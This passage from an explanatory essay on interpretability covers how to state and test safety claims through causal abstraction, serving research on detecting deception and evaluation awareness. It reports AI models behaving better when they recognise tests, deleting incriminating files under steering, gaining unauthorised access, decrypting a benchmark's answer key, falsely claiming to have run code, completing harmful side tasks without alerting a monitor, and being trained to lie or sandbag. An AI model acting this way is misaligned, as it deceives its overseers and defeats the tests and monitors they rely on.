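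We can also compare two networks without saying what either computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* creates variants of each network by changing only parts that don't matter for the task. If two networks use the same algorithm, the first network's activations should resemble those of its own variants no more than they resemble the second network's. The score is 1 if the other network is as likely as a variant to be the closer match, and 0 if a network's own variants are always closer.

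The paper tests this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count its entries. With 100 networks for each algorithm, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect object task, which used GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two.

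This method avoids naming variables, but a person must still know which parts of each network matter. For the indirect object task, earlier studies had identified those parts. The definition of a shared interpretation also depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and according to the paper, dropping that dependence leads to pathological definitions. Even when two networks match, the method doesn't show what they have in common.

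### Do networks share our concepts?

Choosing high-level variables that match human concepts would do little harm if the network used those concepts anyway. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it does. Most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, and a few quantities can summarise the details that do, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learning system will arrive at the same summaries, and most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

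The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Earlier work suggests that several language models have base-10 number features, as we would expect if different learners arrive at the same concepts. But base 10 is a human convention, so the models may share these features only because they were trained on human writing. The low scores between GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that two models can solve the same simple task in different ways. In the Othello model, the network distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, which is close to the researchers' distinction between black and white but not the same.

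If the hypothesis fails, we have to translate between the network's concepts and ours. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem *ontology identification* in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An ontology is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The model may represent the theft internally even though the predicted video looks normal. We would like to train a *reporter* to answer "is the diamond still there?" from the model's activations.

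A reporter that translates what the model represents about the diamond could do as well in training as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the video fools them. The translation may also be difficult to define, because the model's representation of the world might have no simple counterpart to "diamond".

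Causal abstraction requires a state map τ from the model's variables to ours. Interchange interventions can test a proposed map, but only if we know the variable's value on each source input. If we use only videos that people can label correctly, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" always have the same truth value, just as size and colour matched in the auditor's images. Khanzadeh and colleagues could separate size from colour by drawing a small digit in red. To separate the two claims about the diamond, we would need examples of successful deception in which we know the truth by some other means, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu were most concerned about cases in which we don't.

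### Using theory to choose the variables

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that researchers should use more theory when analysing networks, because the choice of alignment map is almost unconstrained, which makes results harder to reproduce and less likely to generalise. It proposes using linguistic theory to set falsifiable limits, with case studies from phonology (speech sounds) and morphology (word structure).

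For example, English speakers pronounce the plural ending differently in "cats", "dogs" and "horses". Linguists usually treat these as three forms of one ending, whose sound depends on the sound before it. A constraint based on this theory might require one subspace of a speech model to represent "plural" for all three kinds of noun. If the swaps worked only with a separate subspace for each kind, that would be evidence that the model does not handle plurals as the theory describes.

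This approach still relies on human concepts, but researchers state them before the experiment so that others can criticise them and test alternatives. It works only if researchers will give up the theory when another account predicts more. For example, a theory of the calendar would have led researchers to choose a variable with twelve values, one for each month. In Llama, that variable passed the tests on months at a stage when the model was still representing the number 14.

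## Writing a safety claim in this language

As the Llama months example shows, the claim "the model has worked out the month by layer 18" is incomplete because its truth depends on which prompts we count. Safety claims such as "the model behaves the same when it is tested" usually leave out even more.

A complete claim has four parts: this algorithm abstracts this network, under this class of alignment maps, on these inputs, to this accuracy. In symbols,

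for some alignment a in K, IIA(L, H, a, P) ≥ θ.

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and K is the set of alignments we allow. P is the distribution from which we draw base and source inputs, and θ is the lowest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) we accept. An example of such a claim is "The equality circuit abstracts this network, under rotations of its first hidden layer, on objects drawn as in training, with an IIA of at least 95%."

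Leaving out any part changes what the claim means. Without the algorithm, the claim is only that "the first layer represents whether the first pair matches". That is true of the copying circuit, where D1 holds the comparison but nothing depends on it. Without the class of maps, the copying circuit satisfies the whole claim, because we can choose a map that performs the final comparison itself. Without the inputs, we can't tell whether the hand-built network satisfies the claim, since it follows the circuit on 0s and 1s but not on numbers in the hundreds. Without the accuracy, a strict reader will reject the claim after one failed swap, while a lenient one may accept an inert site that scores 50%.

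### Presence, independence, absence and agreement

Safety claims about a model's internals differ in logical form, and the form determines what an experiment can show.

| Claim | Example | True if |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model works out whether the user is a child and uses this in its reply. | Some allowed alignment makes an algorithm that uses the variable pass. |
| Independence | The loan decision does not depend on the applicant's ethnicity. | An allowed alignment locates the variable, and swapping it leaves the decision unchanged. |
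| Absence | Nothing in the model computes whether an overseer is watching. | No allowed alignment makes any algorithm that uses the variable pass. |
| Agreement | The reasons the model writes down are its reasons for the answer. | The algorithm described in the written reasoning abstracts the model. |

An independence claim is easy to confirm by mistake. If we swap a direction that affects nothing, the loan decision never changes, and we could report that ethnicity plays no part even if it does. We first have to show that the direction holds ethnicity, for instance by showing that the same swap changes the model's answer to a direct question about the applicant. An independence claim therefore includes a presence claim about a different output. The result also covers only the copy of the variable that we swapped. If the model bases the decision on a second copy, the test will not detect it.

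Absence is the hardest of the four to establish. One working alignment supports a presence claim, but an absence claim requires every allowed alignment to fail for every algorithm that includes the variable, even algorithms nobody has thought of. If a variable depends only on the input, and a layer maps different inputs to different activations, then some decoder can recover the variable from that layer whether or not the network ever computes it. In that case, "nothing inside computes X" is false if it means that X can't be decoded from the activations. The testable claim is that the network doesn't use X, meaning that no allowed alignment gives X the effect that an algorithm assigns to it.

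If K contains every invertible map, this version is also false for any network that meets the conditions of the matching theorem. If K contains only linear maps, an absence claim can be true, but a parasite feature may appear to refute it. In the search for a carry variable in Llama, the failure of rotations could have looked like evidence that the variable was absent, and the later success of more flexible linear maps could have looked like a refutation of that claim.

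We proved one absence claim, that no linear map makes the copying circuit pass as the equality algorithm. The proof was short because the circuit has only two internal variables, and there is no obvious equivalent for a layer with thousands of dimensions. For a language model, an honest claim would instead report the result of a search, such as "no rotation of up to 64 dimensions that we trained, in any of these layers, beat a random rotation by more than five points."

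### One claim worked out in full

One safety claim is "the answer does not depend on whether the model judges that it is being tested". If it is false, good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of good behaviour in use. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this property *evaluation invariance* and quotes the instruction, from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested.

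For "judges", we only need a variable T that is 1 when the model treats its situation as a test and 0 when it treats the situation as real. The word need not imply anything about consciousness. A is the action the model takes, and R is its reply if we ask whether this is a test. We get R from a separate copy of the run, with the same swap, so that the question can't influence the action.

```
            ┌──► T ──► R
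prompt ─────┤
            └──► A
```

R copies T. A is whatever the model does on that prompt in an ordinary run, so we don't have to know how the model chooses its actions. The claim is that there is no arrow from T to A. The rival algorithm has that arrow, and in it the model misbehaves if the prompt offers an opportunity and T is 0.

Suppose some of our prompts are *honeypots*, scenarios that offer the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions. The two algorithms make these predictions:

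| Base | Value of T from the source | Without the arrow | With the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, T = 1 | 0 | R becomes "real"; action unchanged | R becomes "real"; deletes the files |
| Honeypot, T = 0 | 1 | R becomes "test"; action unchanged | R becomes "test"; leaves the files alone |
| Honeypot, T = 1 | 1, from a different task | nothing changes | nothing changes |
| Ordinary task, T = 1 | 0 | R becomes "real"; action unchanged | R becomes "real"; action unchanged |

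Only the first two rows distinguish between the algorithms. The third row checks whether the site holds only T. If the model starts doing the source's task, we have transferred more than T.

The choice of score matters. Suppose T is 1 on half of the prompts, half are honeypots, and the two properties are independent. If we score only the action, an inert site gets 100%. If we require both R and A to match, it gets 50%, because R should follow the source but doesn't. Now suppose a network misbehaves whenever it represents a honeypot as real. Tested against the algorithm without the arrow, it fails only when the base is a honeypot and the source has a different T, so it scores 75%. If only one prompt in a hundred is a honeypot, it scores 99.5%, so we need to measure accuracy on honeypots separately.

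The complete claim might be: "The algorithm without the arrow abstracts this model, under rotations of up to 64 dimensions in a given layer, on honeypots and ordinary tasks drawn equally from prompts with T = 0 and T = 1. R follows the source in at least 95% of swaps, and the action stays the same in at least 99% of swaps into honeypots." We would reject it if R followed the source but the action changed in more than 1% of swaps into honeypots. If no rotation makes R follow the source, we have learned nothing about the action, so the claim remains untested.

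A capable model may recognise every honeypot we can write, however realistic, and then no ordinary run would show how it acts in a honeypot with T = 0. A swap can create this case by taking the value T = 0 from a harmless real conversation. This is the method's main advantage and also its weak point, because combining T = 0 with a prompt full of signs of testing may put the model in a state that no input produces. We would also have to maintain the swap throughout the response, since the model can judge its situation afresh at each new word. Finally, we rely on R to determine the value of T on each source, which fails if the model hides its judgement.

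### What Anthropic's steering experiment showed

A 2025 experiment comes close to this test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations or subtracts one.

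They chose 14 vectors that might represent or support the recognition of tests. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. They then subtracted one vector at a time, at every token.

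| Test | Mentioned testing, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Most produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or in none. Ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so the strength of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to the same steering, and Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement during training.

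This is good evidence against the independence claim for honeypots. The intervention changes what the model reports, as required, and the control is sensible. But it falls short of a test of the formal claim in several ways.

Steering does not set T to a known value. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, notes that an interchange intervention inserts a value the network takes on some real input, while steering does not. Suppose the activations measure 5 along some direction in tests and 2 in real conversations. An interchange intervention changes the 5 to a 2. Steering by subtracting 6 changes it to −1, which might not correspond to anything the model ever represents. Anthropic's researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent.

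The experiment also had no algorithm to predict the result of each intervention, so we cannot calculate an IIA. A rise from 0% to 8% could mean that T determines the action in 8 of 100 honeypots. It could also mean that T determines it in many more but the steering only partly suppressed T, or that the steering damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic discusses the last possibility for a transcript in which the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when the model misbehaves naturally. So we can't use 8% to estimate how often the model would misbehave if it believed the honeypots were real.

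It is also unclear what the vectors encode. All 14 reduced the mentions, but only some changed the actions. If they had all suppressed the same T to a similar degree, we would expect similar effects on conduct. Anthropic suggests that the model has several representations related to testing, some tied more closely to speech than to conduct, so the diagram may need two variables in place of T. Another explanation is that some vectors also encode something about ethics. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not refer to good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out.

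Finally, the path from T to the action is unclear. Writing "this looks like a test" might itself make the model behave well, or T might affect both the writing and the action. Anthropic notes that the results of its automated audits fit either account. We could distinguish the two by changing T while holding the text already written fixed.

### Later evidence on recognising tests

The doubt about a single T has since grown. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it is talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it hardly predicted when a model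 would mention being tested, with a correlation that stayed below 0.19 and was no better than for random directions in four of the six models.

Some of this weakness may come from the data. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, which leaves little variation to correlate, and all the prompts in this comparison came from one honesty benchmark. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in ways other than whether they are tests. However, in three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, moving the activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average rating for mentioning a test. In two of these three, the largest rises were about 0.7 and 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence R, but the experiment did not measure conduct.

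Anthropic repeated its steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview for that model's *System Card* (2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, suppressing the relevant vectors made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. If the arrow from T to A exists, its strength seems to depend on the kind of action, so a claim about "the answer" in general is too broad.

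More recent cards rely heavily on reading the activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. An AI investigator used it on transcripts from the model's tests, mostly transcripts of an early version, which monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model behaved well and didn't mention a test, but its activations suggested that it recognised one. In others, it took an unauthorised action even though it seemed to recognise a test. Since T appears to be 1 in both groups, T alone cannot determine how the model behaves. But neither group shows what the model would have done if T had been 0.

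For the later Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated how far such readings connected the recognition of a test to a concrete choice. cheema reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, meaning the judge found such a connection, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Reporting these figures comes close to claiming an arrow from T to A. However, the judge only interpreted the activations, and nobody changed them. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

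We can also change the prompt. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative forum post, the author added one line to a honeypot: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The comparison uses a single environment, chosen because it had looked informative in an earlier experiment. It shows that the line affects cheating in Fable 5.2, but the line might work through T or simply by signalling that cheating matters here. A swap could distinguish these by keeping the line but setting T to its value from a run without it. The effect passes through T if cheating returns to 34%, and works in some other way if cheating stays at 7%.

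Sometimes an action shows that it depended on the model recognising a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised the web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. A model that took the question for an ordinary request would have had no reason to look for an answer key.

Recognising a test does not necessarily improve a model's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes nothing is real may take less care. If T = 1 prevents misconduct on some prompts and causes it on others, the effects can cancel out in the overall rate.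 With ten prompts of each kind, the rate is the same for T = 0 and T = 1, and comparing rates would suggest that T does not affect conduct. Scoring each swap separately would reveal 20 changed actions.

Researchers could test these methods on models for which they already know the answer. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. In such a model, the arrow from T to A exists by design, so a method that reports that A is independent of T has failed.

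### Whether written reasoning matches the computation

Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Here the algorithm comes from the model's own text, with each intermediate result as a variable and each stated step as a mechanism. The agreement claim is that this algorithm abstracts what the network does, again for some class of maps, some set of inputs and some level of accuracy.

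Suppose a model writes "six tickets at £4 cost £24, and the £3 fee makes £27". If we change the 24 to 30 and let the model continue from there, the written algorithm gives £33. An answer of £27 would suggest that the model didn't use the written step. But a model that corrected the edit would also answer £27, so we need to read the text after the edit before drawing a conclusion.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, takes a useful distinction from Emmons and colleagues. In *chain of thought as computation*, the model needs the text to reach its answer. In *chain of thought as rationalisation*, it doesn't, and the text may be a justification written after the fact:

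```
computation:       question ──► text ──► answer

rationalisation:   question ──► decision ──► answer
                                   │
                                   └──► text
```

In the second diagram, the text, like D1 in the copying circuit, has no causal effect on the output. As Schulz recounts, Emmons and colleagues found that models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text, while other studies found answers that depended on considerations missing from the text. A missing consideration will produce failed predictions only if the bases and sources in our test differ in that respect.

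The simplest causal experiment is to prevent the model from writing any reasoning. In one test of Mythos 5.1, the model had to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic found that, with the model's most successful prompt, it did almost equally well whether it was allowed to reason at length or not at all. Even at the highest setting, it wrote very little reasoning. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would therefore have little evidence to use in this test.

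Removing the reasoning text shows whether the model needs it, but not whether each step does what the text describes. Even the result about need can mislead, because models can gain computing time from meaningless filler words. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would help separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of the extra time. In some Mythos 5.1 transcripts, activation readings suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it, which fits the second diagram. To confirm this, we would have to change the early decision and see whether both the text and the action followed, then change only the text and see whether the action stayed the same.

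Some safety arguments don't need full agreement. Schulz proposes showing that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning it wrote. The text may then contain irrelevant or inaccurate steps, as long as the model cannot omit or disguise the dangerous ones.

### Claims about behaviour and outcomes

Many safety claims don't need this language. "The model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons" describes only inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues can also express such a claim as an abstraction, but testing it only requires checking the outputs. "The model cannot carry out this attack" is also a claim about outputs, and we test it by getting the model to try as hard as it can.

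Other claims concern a model's deployment as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. These conclusions depend on who uses the models, what the models have access to, and how well monitoring and sandboxes work, so no alignment between activations and variables could establish them.

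A single incident can involve claims about both a model's behavior and its internals. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The transcript is enough to show that the statement was false, but the further claim that the model represented the runs as invented is about its internals.

Claims about internals matter most when they support a conclusion about outcomes. The risk report argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because Anthropic's alignment assessment did not reveal any, but it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The reassurance the assessment provides therefore depends on whether there is an arrow from T to A.

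## Belief, intention and deception as variables

In the honeypot example, "judges that it is being tested" became a variable T with two values. For safety, developers also want to know whether a model believes what it writes, what it intends, and whether it is deceiving anyone. We can test claims about belief, intention and deception with interchange interventions only if we can replace these mental words with variables that have definite causes and effects.

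### What it takes to represent something

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

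In one of Harding's examples, BERT has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, but it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. We could use a probe to check whether the activations carry information about parts of speech. To test the rest of the explanation, we could replace the part-of-speech value for "waltzes" with the value "noun" from another sentence. If the explanation is right, BERT should then classify the sentence as grammatical.

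We can apply the same criteria to a belief. Suppose a coding agent has just run some tests, and P is "the tests passed". The agent has something like a belief about P if its activations carry the result, if changing that value changes what the agent does next, and if the value is sometimes wrong. The third criterion lets us distinguish a mistake, where the agent reports a pass because it misread the log, from a lie, where it reports a pass while its activations hold "failed".

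*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that P only if P is true. No false belief could meet the first criterion in that sense, so the criterion must use the looser, statistical sense of "information" that probes measure.

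Harding's criteria cover the parts of a system, and a part that stores "noun" is far from a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more of a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions whose answers we expect the model to know, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

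Their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using data without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in sentences without "not". In a swap experiment, a single alignment map should therefore work for cities, numbers and test results, and swapping in "P is true" should also make the model reject "not P".

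### Deception as a move in a game

In 2023, Ward and colleagues defined deception using *structural causal games*, causal models that also contain decisions and payoffs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and illustrates them with a war game.

A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. A receiver sees only this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the sender is weak. The sender gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

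In equilibrium, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender earns 2 points by defending and would earn only 1 by retreating. The definitions apply as follows:

- An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false. The receiver believes that the sender is strong, because it holds back now and would attack if it saw weakness.
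- An agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the receiver were certain not to attack, a weak sender would retreat and earn 3 points. So it defends in order to prevent an attack.
- A sender *deceives* a receiver about a proposition if it intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender doesn't believe it.

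A weak sender that defends meets all three conditions for deception. These definitions refer only to behaviour, so we can apply them without examining either player's internals. However, the sender defends whatever its type, so under the first definition it has no belief about its type, even though it has observed its type. Judged by this behaviour alone, any speaker that says the same thing whatever the facts are appears to have no belief about them. To find out what such a speaker believes, we need to find another behaviour that depends on the belief or examine its internals.

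Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways of training honest senders. The first removed the arrow from the sender's decision to the receiver's decision during training. This prevented deception in the war game, but the sender learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn points only by influencing the receiver's decision, honestly or not. The second method checked each candidate policy for deception. It worked in both games, but it is practical only when there are few possible situations, because the check runs through all of them.

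### From deceptive outputs to their causes

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) begins with a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether the program says it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit the trade or cover it up. A quarter of the time, the program announces both a trade and a cover-up. A coin toss selects the cover-up regardless of its effect on anyone, so the output alone does not show a deceptive mechanism.

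To separate such cases, Shkolnikov varied the prompts given to two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured the probabilities of different answers. Each result bears on how we should choose variables, although the experiments did not swap activations.

One experiment examined models' reports of their earlier states. The models saw ten options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. But the text before that question was identical in every run, and therefore so was the internal state, so no run could have contained a choice that the others lacked. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that answer about 99.9% of the probability, so they could report an earlier choice when there was one. If we use a model's later answer to label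 its earlier belief, we may be labelling something that formed only when we asked the question.

Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a model can give a false answer while assigning the true one a higher probability. A second experiment tested this with a task about an equipment log. The sampling settings allowed a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. A high-level variable for what the model asserts should therefore represent the probabilities rather than a single sampled word.

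The third experiment is the most relevant to deception. The model plays a trading system called Alpha that has traded on a confidential tip, and a manager called Amy asks about it. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows nothing about the tip. In the other, she has already seen it, so a denial can't mislead her. With no money at stake, Gemma favoured concealment by 33 percentage points more when Amy didn't know about the tip, and Qwen by 13 points more.

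This is evidence that the listener's knowledge affects what the models say. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "no" was the concealing answer, but only 8 and 1 when "yes" was. A variable for "Amy can still be misled" should work under either wording, so it can explain at most part of the effect. The sentence about Amy's knowledge may also have changed other things in the model, which a swap could help rule out.

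Finally, Shkolnikov asked where the strategy came from. Explicitly instructing the model to hide the source increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving it only a goal and a reason to hide the source. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment so far has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself rather than to its prompt or training. Causal abstraction can't determine where an objective came from either, because a swap only tests what a variable does now.

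### A small model of lying

We can now write an algorithm for the coding agent, with three internal variables and two outputs:

- B is 1 if the agent represents the tests as passed, and 0 if it represents them as failed.
- K is 1 if it represents the user as having seen the log.
- G is 1 if it is trying to get the user's approval.
- S is its statement, "passed" or "failed".
- A is what it does next if we let it carry on working in a separate copy of the run. It repairs the code if B is 0 and moves on if B is 1.

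```
B ──┬───────────► A
    │
    └──► S ◄──┬── K
              │
              └── G
```

The rule for S is that the agent states "passed" if G is 1 and K is 0, and otherwise reports B truthfully. It lies in only one of the eight combinations of values, when the tests failed, the user doesn't know, and the agent wants approval. We take that case as the base and swap in values from other runs:

| Value swapped in | Statement S | Next step A |
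|---|---|---|
| none | "passed" | repairs the code |
| K = 1, the user has seen the log | "failed" | repairs the code |
| G = 0, approval doesn't matter | "failed" | repairs the code |
| B = 1, the tests passed | "passed" | moves on |
| B = 1 and G = 0 | "passed" | moves on |

The fourth row shows why we need A. While the agent is lying, its statement doesn't depend on its belief, so swapping B leaves S unchanged, just as swapping a site with no effect would. We can see the belief only in what the agent does. Comparing the last row with the third shows that B affects S once the motive to lie is gone.

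These swaps would also rule out more innocent explanations. If the agent had misread the log, it would move on instead of repairing the code. If it had merely learned to end every task with "all tests passed", swapping K or G would change nothing.

As with the honeypots, the one combination in which the algorithm lies needs a separate score. If all eight combinations are equally common, an agent that always reports B honestly will match the lying algorithm's statements in 87.5% of swaps, because the two differ only in that combination.

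Labelling the sources is easy for B and K, because we know what the log contains and whether the prompt mentions that the user has read it. It is harder for G. We can write prompts that give the agent a reason to want approval, but we have no labelled examples of a goal that the agent acquired in training and that nobody knows about.

### Could deception have no variable of its own?

When we call a system deceptive, we describe it as an agent with beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour *the intentional stance*. An algorithm describes the system differently, and its parts need not correspond to particular beliefs or aims. Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor who is shown the colleges, libraries and laboratories of a university and then asks where the university is. Looking for deception inside a network might be the same kind of mistake.

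Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example from chess in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A program might use discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, so often that opponents learn to expect them. But the program need not represent discovered attacks anywhere, because it can find each one through a new search of the possible moves. A more extreme case is a huge table that stores a language model's answer to every question. Some of those answers might count as lies, but the table would have no internal feature that marks them.

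The small model of lying partly answers this objection. Its only variables are for a belief, a listener and a goal, and the lie is a pattern in how they combine. So deception could be testable without a variable of its own, as long as its components have variables.

The ingredients might not have variables either, in which case no alignment for K would make the swaps change the statement as predicted. Such a failure wouldn't show that the agent is honest. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour, even if the system doesn't represent the belief explicitly. On that view, an agent can deceive people in a way that this method cannot detect.

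The evidence that real models have such variables is mixed. Smith and colleagues point out that models have so far needed to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deception, which gives detectors something consistent to look for. The Mythos 5.1 result, in which the model carried out a harmful side task almost as well without written reasoning, suggests that this may not last. Shkolnikov cites 2026 work by Mendozza and Søgaard that found representations sensitive to truth in models' activations and changed the models' behaviour by steering them. That supports a variable like B, but not one for an intention to mislead.

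### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

To check a deception detector, we need examples that we know are deceptive and others that we know are honest. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't have such examples.

A reflex can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, might be misleading its owner on purpose, or it might have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. The same doubt arises about a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor, though it may not have planned to.

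Role-play causes a different problem. In one honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone. The small model of lying would need another variable for whether the agent treats the user as real.

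A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They did not see the same effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. So a model that gives the wrong name may be sincere, and a deception detector may be right not to flag it.

Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't solve these problems, since it changes the model's outputs but might not preserve the contrary belief. Labels from the written reasoning cover only the deception that a model puts into words. Smith and colleagues also note that we often catch human liars because their actions contradict their words, but in ordinary conversation a model's only actions are its statements. They see more promise in studying agents, which can act as well as talk. The variable A in the coding example depends on that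 difference.

### Lie detectors on models with checked beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of existing models trained to lie and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. To build better examples, they trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each model reasons openly about a hidden behaviour but denies it in its answer. For example, some models act on a hidden belief that the user is a woman but deny having any information about the user's gender.

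The researchers kept only the runs in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief. Training had included such reasoning, so they also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model used "allée", the feminine form. On such tasks, the gender models built on the newer Qwen showed the intended belief 78% of the time, and those built on the older Qwen showed it 60% of the time. Models trained to hide their ability in mathematics reasoned about hiding it on 94% of new problems.

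The researchers then tried several lie detectors. The Apollo probe reads the model's activations while it answers. The "did you lie?" probe reads them while the model replies to that question. A third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, and the ranking score measures how well it ranks lies above honest answers. Chance is 0.5 on both measures, and the figures are medians.

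| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
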